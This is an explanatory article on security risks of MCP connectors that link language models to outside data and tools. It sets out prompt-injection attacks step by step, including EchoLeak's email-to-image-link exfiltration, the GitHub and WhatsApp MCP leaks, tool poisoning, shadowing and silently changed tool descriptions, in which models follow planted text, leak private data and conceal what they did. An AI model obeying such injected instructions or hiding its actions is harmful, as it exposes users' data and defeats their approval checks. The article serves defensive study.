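# Security risks of connector protocols that let language models use external data and tools

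## How connectors join a language model to outside data and tools

A connector is software that links a language model to an outside data source or tool, such as a company's accounts, a calendar or a code repository. Language models are the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, a model only takes in text and produces more text. It can't read private files, look up events after its training, send an email or change a record. Connectors give it access to outside data and the ability to act. Most connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages they send and receive, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

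The same access that makes connectors useful also creates security risks. A channel that carries a firm's invoices to a model can also carry text that a stranger wrote to steer the model, and a model that can query a database can pass the results to the wrong party. Both problems predate MCP, so it helps to know what came before it as well as what passes over the connection.

### From custom links to a common standard

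Schemes for giving a language model tools work in much the same way. A developer describes the tool in words, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary code carries out the request. The model never runs other software directly. OpenAI released two early schemes of this kind in 2023.

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March, with Expedia, Slack and Wolfram among the first partners. Each plugin had a small file containing two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. When a user switched a plugin on, ChatGPT added its documentation to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that red teamers (people who attack a product to find its flaws) had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails, misuse the information they received and carry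 out prompt injection, which means placing text in data so that a model treats it as an instruction. OpenAI has since retired plugins.

Function calling followed in June. A developer could describe any function to the model. When a user's question called for that function, the model would respond with JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) that named the function and filled in its arguments. For example, a question about the weather in Boston would become a call to a weather function with "Boston" as the location. The programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI* (2023) explains that the developer's own code then runs the function and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) also warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could make the model take unintended actions, as a proof-of-concept exploit had shown. The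 company advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI described this central weakness and the two standard remedies seventeen months before MCP existed.

Function calling left each developer to write the code connecting a model to outside services. Linking ten applications to twenty services this way can take up to two hundred separate integrations, but if all thirty follow one standard, each needs only one implementation. Anthropic made this argument in its launch post, *Model Context Protocol*, writing that every new data source "requires its own custom implementation". Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had built the protocol over the preceding months. Anthropic released it with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

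Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months. OpenAI announced support on March 26, 2025, first in its toolkit for building agents, with ChatGPT's desktop app to follow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described the move as notable partly because the standard came from OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then announced support for the Gemini models, according to Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. More than 10,000 public MCP servers were active at that point, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

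Use of the protocol has grown steeply since then. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the protocol's software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, had more than 700 million monthly downloads in late November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The number of connectors in Claude's directory is easier to interpret. It rose from about 75 in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that millions of people used them daily. Actual use may be rising faster still. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls had reached 98 times their January level by August, but does not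 give the underlying count. Calls have grown this much partly because one request can set off several. To help someone prepare for a meeting, ChatGPT may consult a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive in turn, and each call sends out data and brings in text.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. Inside the host, each client handles the connection to one connector, so a host with five connectors has five clients. The server, at the other end of the connection, is the program that offers the data or tools. Despite the name, an MCP server can be a small program on the user's own laptop rather than a machine in a data center.

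Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' guide, *Architecture overview*, describes a tool as a function that the application can invoke to perform an action, such as querying a database or writing a file. A resource is data to read, such as a document or a database record. A prompt is a reusable template for working with the model and may include a few worked examples. Most of the security literature concerns tools, because they perform actions and the model chooses which one to use and when.

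The first version of MCP worked only on one machine. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024), published on launch day, described how Claude Desktop started each server as a separate process and exchanged messages with it over standard input and output, a program's basic text channels. MCP's name for this kind of connection is stdio. Remote connections use HTTP, the protocol of the web, and a single remote server typically handles many clients. Anthropic extended Claude to remote services in 2025, with Jira and PayPal in the first batch, according to The Decoder's *Claude gets research upgrade and new app integrations*. "Local" refers only to where the server program runs, so a local server can still fetch pages from the internet or send data there.

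The client identifies the user's account to a remote service by presenting an access token, a credential that lets software act on that account within stated limits. The maintainers recommend obtaining tokens through OAuth, which lets a user give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. If a token permits only reading invoices, and the accounting service enforces that limit, the model cannot use the token to pay an invoice, even by mistake.

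MCP covers only the exchange between client and server. The host's developers decide how the host uses the model and what it does with the text it receives. Two applications can therefore run the same connector, comply fully with the standard, and expose their users to quite different risks.

### A request for unpaid invoices

Suppose an office manager types "Which supplier invoices haven't we paid?" into a chat application with a connector to the firm's accounting service. The messages below are invented and shortened, but they follow the sequence in the maintainers' walkthrough. Real messages also carry metadata such as identifiers and version numbers.

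Before the model can use anything, the client has to find out what the server offers, so it asks for a list of tools:

```json
{ "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server returns one entry per tool. Here there is only one:

```json
{ "tools": [ {
    "name": "find_invoices",
    "description": "Look up supplier invoices by payment status. Use for questions about bills the company owes or has paid.",
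    "inputSchema": { "status": "text", "supplier": "text, optional" }
} ] }
```

The host merges such lists from all its connected servers and makes them available to the model. The second field is the tool description, which the server supplies to tell the model what a tool does and how to call it. The model matches the manager's question to `find_invoices` by reading text like this, not by following a rule that a programmer wrote. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes this as MCP's defining characteristic and the source of a new kind of exposure, since anyone who can write into a field that the model reads can influence its decisions without changing any code.

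Having settled on the tool, the model emits a call. The call is just more text. The host intercepts it, works out which client is responsible, and that client sends:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "find_invoices",
              "arguments": { "status": "unpaid" } } }
```

The server checks the token, looks in the accounts and answers:

```json
{ "content": [
    { "type": "text",
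      "text": "2 unpaid. No. 1041, Hartley Joinery, $1,250, due Nov 3, supplier's note: 'Second visit included.' No. 1057, Osei Catering, $480, due Nov 21." },
    { "type": "resource_link",
      "name": "Invoice 1041",
      "uri": "invoices/1041.pdf" }
] }
```

The host adds this answer to the context, and the model replies that two invoices totaling $1,730 are outstanding and that Hartley Joinery's has been due since November 3.

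If the model had added a third invoice or got the total wrong, that would be a hallucination, a statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support. The connector gives the model the correct figures, which should help, but the model still composes its reply one piece at a time, as it would without a connector.

The manager may have had a chance to refuse at some point in this sequence. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and that the application should show the call's inputs before sending them. In a technical standard, "should" is weaker than "must" and marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The same document also leaves the design of the user interface open.

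### Where outside text comes in and where data goes out

In the invoice example, the model reads outside text before the server looks up any bills, because whoever runs the server wrote the tool description that the model uses to decide what to do. A server can also notify clients that its tools have changed, and a client typically then fetches the new list. The description the model reads today may therefore differ from the one the manager's firm checked when it installed the connector.

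Since November 2026, Claude has also accepted skills from servers, in a public beta announced in Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). A skill is a set of written directions for a whole job, whereas a tool description covers a single function. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026), reported that Claude loads a skill only when the work requires it and that skills update along with the server, without separate installation. This convenience also helps malicious server operators. Because all skills consist of instructions, a harmful skill can't be identified by its form.

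Tool results also bring outside text into the model's context, and that text may come from someone other than the server's operator. The accounting company runs the server, but Hartley Joinery wrote the note on invoice 1041, which the model reads alongside the manager's question. If the note contained an instruction to the model, and the model followed it, the joiner would have carried out an indirect prompt injection. The injection is "indirect" because the instruction arrives through a document, message or tool result rather than from the user. The attack is possible because a model can't reliably tell which parts of its context carry authority. Error messages create the same risk. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error text to the model so that it can correct its call and try again, so even a failed call can deliver text chosen by the server.

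A resource such as the linked PDF can bring a whole document into the context. In this case, a supplier wrote all of it, and it can be longer than the note on the invoice, which had to fit in a database field.

Data also leaves by several routes. The most obvious is the call's arguments. In the example they are one harmless word, but the model writes them and can draw on anything in its context. If the manager had mentioned earlier in the conversation that the firm was short of cash and wanted to know whom it could put off paying, the model might include that in a search field for completeness, which would send it to the accounting company. Material from other connectors can leak the same way, because the host gives the model a single context for all servers. The specification advises showing users the inputs to a call, with the stated aim of preventing malicious or accidental data exfiltration,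 meaning the removal of data to somewhere it shouldn't go.

A server can record the calls it receives. A remote server's logs belong to its operator, and neither the host nor the user can inspect or erase them through the protocol. A server's developer may also mark an argument so that the client copies it into the header of the HTTP request. This helps network equipment sort traffic, but it also lets machines that handle the request along the route read the argument before it reaches the server. The specification warns developers against doing this with passwords, tokens or personal details. A server may also respond to a call by asking the user for more information through a form, and whatever the user types goes to the server.

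The last way data can leave doesn't involve tools. A model's reply can include a link or image address that contains data. When the manager clicks the link, or the application loads the image automatically, the request sends that data to whoever runs the site. A confirmation prompt on tool calls doesn't prevent this, because the model hasn't made a call.

An attacker needs a way to get instructions to the model and a way to get data out. Hartley Joinery could in principle learn what the firm pays its other suppliers if the model followed an instruction in an invoice and put the figures into a link in its answer. Testing is needed to show whether current models would do this, and how often.

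A connected model inherits some of these risks, and the connection creates others. Even without tools, a chatbot can invent figures, and a manager who pastes a supplier's invoice into one exposes it to whatever the supplier wrote. Other risks depend on the connection, such as the token that opens the accounts, or the description that changes after the firm has accepted it. The instruction in the invoice is harder to classify because it exploits a weakness in the model that was known in 2023, but the connector fetched the invoice although no one had asked for it, and gave the model a way to act on the instruction.

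## The view that the danger lies in the language model

Some security specialists would blame the model for obeying the instruction in the supplier's invoice. The connector fetched the right document, and the accounting service checked the token. The failure came only when the model mistook a sentence in the invoice for an order from the office manager. If they are right, MCP is one of many ways such an instruction can reach a model, and rewriting the protocol would not fix the weakness.

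Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, applied this argument to MCP within five months of its launch. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, he reviewed the first published attacks and concluded that "these vulnerabilities are not inherent to the MCP protocol itself". He argued that they arise whenever a model has tools and might read text from someone untrustworthy. One of the attacks used a malicious server to turn a WhatsApp connector against its owner. Willison pointed out that the attacker might not need the malicious server, because anyone who can send the owner a WhatsApp message can put text in front of the model, and the connector itself can send messages out.

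The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar diagnosis in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C wrote that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Two weeks later, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells the models in question.

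### One stream of tokens

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the invoice example, the sequence of tokens contains the host's standing instructions, the tool description, the manager's question and the list of invoices with the supplier's note. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The expression doesn't record who wrote each token. Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

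Hosts put labels around the user's turn and around tool results, and developers train models to give some labels more authority than others. But the labels are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models went by the style of a passage more than by the label around it (summarized by Willison in June 2026 in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*). Some of the attacks imitated the way a model writes its private reasoning. Rewording the text to remove that style but keep its meaning cut the average success rate in the paper's dataset from 61% to 10%. Attackers can choose the style of their text, so labels offer little protection when the model gives more weight to style.

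Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, the attack Willison named it after. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into an ordinary web form, and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database never reads a value as part of the command. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix, and a language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

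David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers for them. David C argues that engineers can't fully repair this flaw in a language model, as they usually can in an ordinary program, so they should limit the model's powers and accept that some risk will remain.

A blanket rule against obeying text in documents wouldn't work well either. A user who asks an assistant to work through a colleague's emailed checklist wants the model to take instructions from an email. Whether a sentence counts as data or an instruction depends partly on what the user meant, and the model has to infer that from the same stream of text.

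Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect form of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, well over a year before MCP. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that a stranger could plant instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them. The researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes, all of which returned prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the code of web pages that it read.

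The planted instructions steered both systems. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a web page. In the mock assistant, a hostile email could make the model forward it to everyone in the address book, so that it spread like a computer worm. Greshake and colleagues concluded that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled". Their worked examples are enough to show that the weakness exists, but they did not measure how often the attacks succeed.

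People who hold this view disagree about how far better models would help. David C describes a structural defect, which greater intelligence wouldn't obviously fix. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the attacks to the tricks swindlers play on people. It describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that posed as a routine follow-up about personnel files and worked half the time in testing. On this account, a more intelligent model should be harder to fool, and OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" one to resist such tricks better than a human employee would. But it still recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

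Willison's position has shifted a little. In June 2026 he wrote that the labs' training seemed to make injections much harder, but that he still wouldn't put a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its coding agent with its newest models, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

### Three conditions for stealing data

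Willison's best-known contribution to the subject is a rule for spotting dangerous setups, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker can steal data through a model that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The rule isn't specific to any protocol, and a user can apply it without knowing how the model works.

Completely removing any one of the three conditions would stop the theft in the office manager's example. If the assistant could open only Hartley Joinery's invoices, an instruction in one of them couldn't make it reveal what the firm pays its caterer. If it read only documents that the firm's own staff had written, the joiner would have nowhere to put the instruction. If it couldn't send anything or display a link or an outside image, the joiner might get the figures into the manager's chat window but would never see them.

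The first two conditions are hard to give up. People connect an assistant to their accounts so that it can use their private information, and email, calendars and support tickets are full of text written by other people. Willison therefore considers the route by which data can leave the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting built on this principle, which confines browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off features such as deep research and agent mode. In workplaces where an administrator manages ChatGPT, the setting doesn't automatically switch off every connected app, so the administrator has to judge which apps could be used to send data out.

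Data can also leak through a very narrow channel. Anthropic let Claude's page-reading tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened, so an attacker couldn't have the model write a secret into a new address. Willison described in July 2026, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, how Ayush Paul got around this with a website of alphabetical links. Claude spelled out the user's details one letter at a time by choosing which links to open, and Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

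Data theft is the only harm that needs all three conditions, since an unwanted action needs just a hostile text and a tool that can act. OpenAI trained a model to search for injections against the agent in its Atlas browser, and one attack the model found began with an email planted in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

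An attacker needs only hostile text to make the model give a false answer. Greshake and colleagues used hidden instructions to make Bing Chat give wrong summaries of what it had found. In the office, a supplier's note might lead the assistant to report that the supplier's own bill was the only urgent one. Blocking the routes by which data could leave doesn't stop this, and OpenAI warns that Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent such wrong answers.

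### Attacks on connectors that did their job

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the most thoroughly documented case and did not involve MCP. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats through Microsoft's own interface. Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, found in January 2025 that an outsider could steal from that material by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the sequence:

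1. The attacker sends an employee a long email. Its sections carry headings on everyday office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and each repeats the same instructions. This raises the chance that Copilot's search will pick up the email, whatever the employee asks about.
2. The email gets past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections because its wording addresses the human recipient and never mentions an AI.
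3. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and both go into the model's context.
4. The model follows the email. It picks out the most sensitive item in its context and writes it into a web address in the reply. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but the filter misses a less common way of writing them.
5. The address is that of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without a click. The browser accepts images only from approved domains. One of these hosts a Teams service that will fetch any address it receives, and it passes the request, with the secret inside, to the attacker's server.

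The instructions also told the recipient never to refer to the email, so Copilot's reply did not cite it. Security writers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they do have to use Copilot.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the attack in June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft reported that the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak was a demonstration against a real product.

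The well-known EchoLeak attack is mixed evidence that the danger lies in the model. It relied on ordinary web-security gaps in the link filter and the Teams relay, and closing either would have stopped the attack in its zero-click form. Similar gaps keep appearing. Researchers got data out of Salesforce's agent in 2025 through a domain that had expired but was still on the approved list, and out of the email assistant Superhuman through Google Forms. But the web gaps only gave the data a way out. The model still had to follow instructions in a stranger's email to find the secret and write it into the address. In Fortune (2025), Aim's Gruss said that the long-term fix would take a fundamental redesign. Aim sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about its broader claims.

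Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter set of questions and answers, mentions that organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would remove the untrusted content, but Copilot could then no longer help with mail from outside.

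The GitHub case did involve MCP. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, some public and some private, and its official MCP server lets a model work with any that the user's account can open. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) reported the attack. The attacker posts an issue (a comment or bug report, which anyone can file) on a developer's public repository. When the developer asks an assistant to look at the open issues, the model reads the attacker's text, follows its instructions to read the private repositories, and copies what it finds into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone can read it.

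The server was built to carry out every call in that sequence. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes a proof of concept, run with Claude Desktop, that used no bug in the server. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who found the flaw, told DevClass that it lay in the architecture and not in GitHub's code (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). A developer who checked every action before approving it could have stopped the attack, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner suspected that many users choose "always allow".

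General Analysis, a security company, built its demonstration around Supabase, which hosts databases for other firms' applications. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario. A developer asks the AI code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions for the model from an attacker posing as a customer. Cursor is connected through an account that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows, so the model can read private tables. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that the model would then write the private data into a text field that the attacker could see. The attack didn't need an email or an outside web address because the attacker could read the stolen data in the same database it came from. General Analysis set up the whole scenario itself, and no customer lost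 data.

An attack in early 2026 had real victims, though it used no connector to private data. Cline, a popular coding assistant, had an AI agent sort new issues on its GitHub page. The agent could run commands, and its prompt included each issue's title. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a hostile title could make the agent install an attacker's software. One of Willison's three conditions appeared to be missing, because the sorting job had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline's releases. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release job, which did have them. Cline was slow to act on Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered release. According to Willison, the release only installed the AI assistant OpenClaw, but the attacker could have done far worse with the same access.

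The attacks on Copilot, GitHub and Supabase showed what was possible, while the one on Cline did people mild harm. In September 2025 Willison said that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, and by May 2026 the disaster he had predicted had still not happened. The low count of known victims should lower estimates of the present harm, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying flaw, which researchers had demonstrated in several products.

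### Exchanging the protocol

If the danger lies in the model, the attacks should also work without MCP, as EchoLeak and the attack on Cline did. If a developer had instead connected the model to GitHub through a private integration, using OpenAI's function calling and the same access token, the model would still have read the stranger's issue. It could still have opened the private repositories and written to the public one. The same is true of the Supabase attack.

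Researchers were also finding attacks of this type before MCP's release. Willison lists fourteen AI products in which they had found such attacks before mid-2025, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Eleven of the entries predate MCP.

Some attacks would not work unchanged if MCP were replaced by another scheme. Embrace The Red's *MCP* identifies the discovery of tools at run time as MCP's main difference from older schemes. An attacker who alters a tool description after the user has approved it relies on that feature or something like it. Such attacks are the strongest evidence that the danger lies in the protocol's design.

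The test also has a limit that its users don't always acknowledge. If the developer keeps MCP but replaces the model with an ordinary script that lists open issues, the GitHub attack no longer works, because the script only copies the hostile text to the screen. But the attack also fails if the developer keeps both MCP and the model and issues a token that opens only the public repository. The attack needs both a model that follows the hostile text and a token that opens more than the public repository, so removing either one prevents it. Replacing the protocol shows that MCP isn't necessary for these attacks, but it doesn't show that the model is the only thing worth fixing.

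Those who hold this view can reasonably answer that a token with broad permissions is much less risky in an ordinary script, because the script can't be talked into misusing it. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the GitHub case, an assistant that had just read a stranger's issue could open only the public repositories, because those are all the stranger could open. The rule limits permissions, but it is needed because the model can't keep the stranger's words apart from the user's.

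### Dangerous combinations made easy

The best-known objection comes from Willison himself. Two months after writing that the vulnerabilities were not inherent to MCP, he wrote that the problem with the protocol is that it "encourages users to mix and match tools from different sources". A standard protocol lets people combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in a few minutes, often without noticing. Someone with four connectors that read private data, five that bring in other people's text and three that can send something has sixty combinations that meet all three conditions, and the next connector adds more. When a programmer had to spend days building each connection, far fewer people had such a collection.

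The objection is sound about frequency but weaker against the claim about mechanism, and the best-known cases don't fit it especially well. Microsoft combined all three conditions inside Copilot without any open standard. GitHub's server and Supabase's server each supplied all three without users combining it with anything else.

Mixing connectors from several sources matters more when an attack has to be fixed. Willison observed that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the attacks on his list, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Microsoft could do that for EchoLeak without any action from its customers because it controlled the assistant, the search and the page that displayed the answer. With connectors from several sources, one company may supply the model and another the server through which data leaves, while the user decides what to combine, so none of them controls the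 whole path.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its remote MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens, citing prompt injection as one reason. The scan stops such secrets from leaking through public repositories, but a paragraph from a private repository that contains no password or token could still pass through, and the scan does not cover the other connectors in the same assistant.

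## The view that the danger lies in the protocol's design

Critics of MCP's design mostly accept that language models are easy to fool. They object that the protocol gives outsiders a standing way to instruct the model and leaves most of the safeguards to product developers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) made this case in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), which compares the standard to early web protocols. It criticizes MCP's "flexible and underspecified design", which gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use it safely.

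The criticism is most convincing when an attack depends on a particular feature of the specification, because changing that feature should stop the attack. Researchers published several such attacks within five months of MCP's launch.

### Instructions in the tool description

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs, which later found the GitHub attack, published *MCP Security Notification*. It described tool poisoning, the company's term for prompt injection placed in a tool description. The researchers wrote a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to open two files on the user's computer, copy their contents into a spare argument of the call and not mention doing so. One file held a private key for logging in to other machines, and the other was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes their credentials.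 When the user asked Cursor for a sum, the model sent the contents of both files to the server.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid the argument containing the key, so the user couldn't see what they were approving.

This attack relies on the description field, which the Model Context Protocol specification defines as a human-readable account of what the tool does, with no limit on its content. The maintainers are stricter about annotations, a separate set of optional labels that state things such as whether a tool only reads data. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) described this rule as a compromise, which leaves each client to decide how much to trust a label. A client can ignore an annotation and still use the tool, but it can't hide the description from the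 model, because the model would no longer know what the tool was for.

Tool descriptions are a difficulty for the view that the model is to blame, because they are supposed to contain instructions. A better model might learn to disregard an instruction in an invoice, where it is out of place, but it can't reject every instruction in a tool description. An honest description might tell the model to look up a supplier's number before searching for invoices. The model has to judge whether each instruction serves the user, and the person who wrote the description may have worked hard to make a bad one look necessary.

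The user doesn't have to ask for the hostile tool. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents an attack in which the tool's description instructs the model to forward the whole conversation as soon as the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker can also choose a trigger that appears only in conversations containing something valuable, such as a credential. The server then receives little else, which makes the theft harder to notice.

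ChatGPT's plugins had already let outside companies write tool descriptions that the model reads. Function calling ended this, because the application's own developer wrote the descriptions. MCP again lets outsiders write them, since whoever runs a server supplies its descriptions and anyone can run one.

### Interference between servers

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a legitimate server that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, the model sent the message to the attacker. It didn't mention the changed recipient, which appeared only in the call's arguments. Security writers call this attack shadowing. The model never used the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would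 have listed only the legitimate server.

The attack is possible because the host puts every server's descriptions into one context, and the specification sets no boundary between them. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) list this as one of three weaknesses they attribute to the protocol rather than to careless programming. They concede that MCP's designers chose it on purpose. Many useful jobs require tools to work together, for example when one server reads a settings file and another uses it to query a database, and strict separation would prevent them. Maloyan and Namiot object that nobody asks the user to agree to the mixing, and that the protocol offers no way to set a policy on it. They also tried to measure how much the mixing helps attackers.

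Servers can also interfere with one another through their tools' names. The specification calls for unique names only within a single server. Suppose the office manager's firm adds a second server that also offers a tool called `find_invoices`. A host that identifies tools by name alone might send the manager's request to the wrong server, revealing what the firm was looking for and allowing that server to return fake invoices. The maintainers recommend that clients add a server identifier to each tool's name. They warn against using a server's self-reported name as the identifier, because two servers can have the same name.

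The NSA describes a more serious version, in which some software that coordinates MCP tools looked up the tools' names in public registries or local code, and attackers used a matching name to get their own code loaded. Improving the model would not help, because the mistake happens in ordinary software after the model has chosen correctly.

Adding identifiers to tool names resolves clashes but doesn't prevent shadowing. In the email experiment, the hostile description referred to the other server's tool by its longer name.

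### Changes after approval

The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to change its tools after the user has approved them, since the list "MAY change over time". The server notifies only clients that have subscribed to changes, and the notice contains no details. The rules for tools do not require the client to ask the user to approve the tools again.

A tool's definition also has no version number. To detect a change, a client must keep a copy of the old text or a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if any word does. Invariant Labs recommended that clients do this and compared the problem to public repositories of Python software, where an author can upload a harmless package and add malicious code later.

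Such a check is easy to write. The protocol's defenders can point out that a developer could add it today without anyone's permission, and its critics can reply that a safeguard this easy to add should have been compulsory. The check would inconvenience users, since honest companies also revise their descriptions, and each revision would trigger another request for approval.

The revision of the specification published on July 28, 2026 slightly limited how servers can change their tool lists. A server must not vary its list from one connection to the next, but it may still vary the list by account, which is useful for hiding tools that an employee has no right to use. Someone who inspects a server from one account therefore can't be sure which tools another account will receive. The operator of a hostile server also has no reason to follow the rule.

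### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combined shadowing with a change after approval. The user's assistant, which could be Cursor or Claude Desktop, was connected to two servers. One was a legitimate connector for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and the other belonged to the attacker and offered a random fact of the day.

When the user installed and approved the second server, its description said only that it supplied facts. On its second launch, the server replaced this with a description about WhatsApp. The new description instructed the model to send outgoing messages through a certain phone number and to include the user's recent chats in each one, so that the supposed relay could verify the sender. Neither program notified the user of the change.

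The user then asked the assistant to send a message. The model called the legitimate WhatsApp tool, but it set the attacker's number as the recipient and added the chat history to the text. WhatsApp delivered the message, and its encryption didn't help because the stolen chats were sent from the user's own account. The malicious server only supplied text. It never ran its tool or contacted the WhatsApp server, so running it in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, wouldn't have helped either.

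Both assistants asked the user to confirm each call, and Cursor's dialog contained the stolen chats, so the NSA's account of the case goes too far in saying that the data left without the user's notice or approval. But the dialog displayed the word "Hi" and hid the rest far to the right, where the user would have had to scroll to see it. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people would check against their contacts.

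A rule requiring fresh approval would have given the user a chance to catch the new description, if the client displayed all of it. A boundary between the servers would have stopped the attack even if the user noticed nothing. The misleading dialog was a flaw in the product that its developer could have fixed under any protocol.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a second experiment without a hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The assistant read the message while listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. Willison had argued that such an attack should be possible, and the experiment shows that data theft through this connector requires neither shadowing nor a change after approval.

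The second attack, however, was somewhat harder to carry out. The original wording failed, and the attack worked only after the researchers disguised the text as part of the connector's own output. They suspected that developers train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a hostile server is better placed to give a model orders than a stranger who can only send a message. Their explanation was a guess based on one setup, but it fits the design critics' argument well.

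### Servers that ask the model for text

Sampling, part of MCP since the first specification in November 2024, lets a server request that the client's model generate text. For example, a server that summarizes documents could use the user's model, so its developer wouldn't need an account with an AI company. The client is supposed to get a person's approval first.

Maloyan and Namiot object that the server can label its text as coming from the user. A host that passes this label on gives the model no sign that a server wrote the request. They found that Claude Desktop and the coding assistants Cursor and Continue did not mark such messages on screen. They blame the specification, because it lets servers use the label and doesn't require hosts to show where the text came from.

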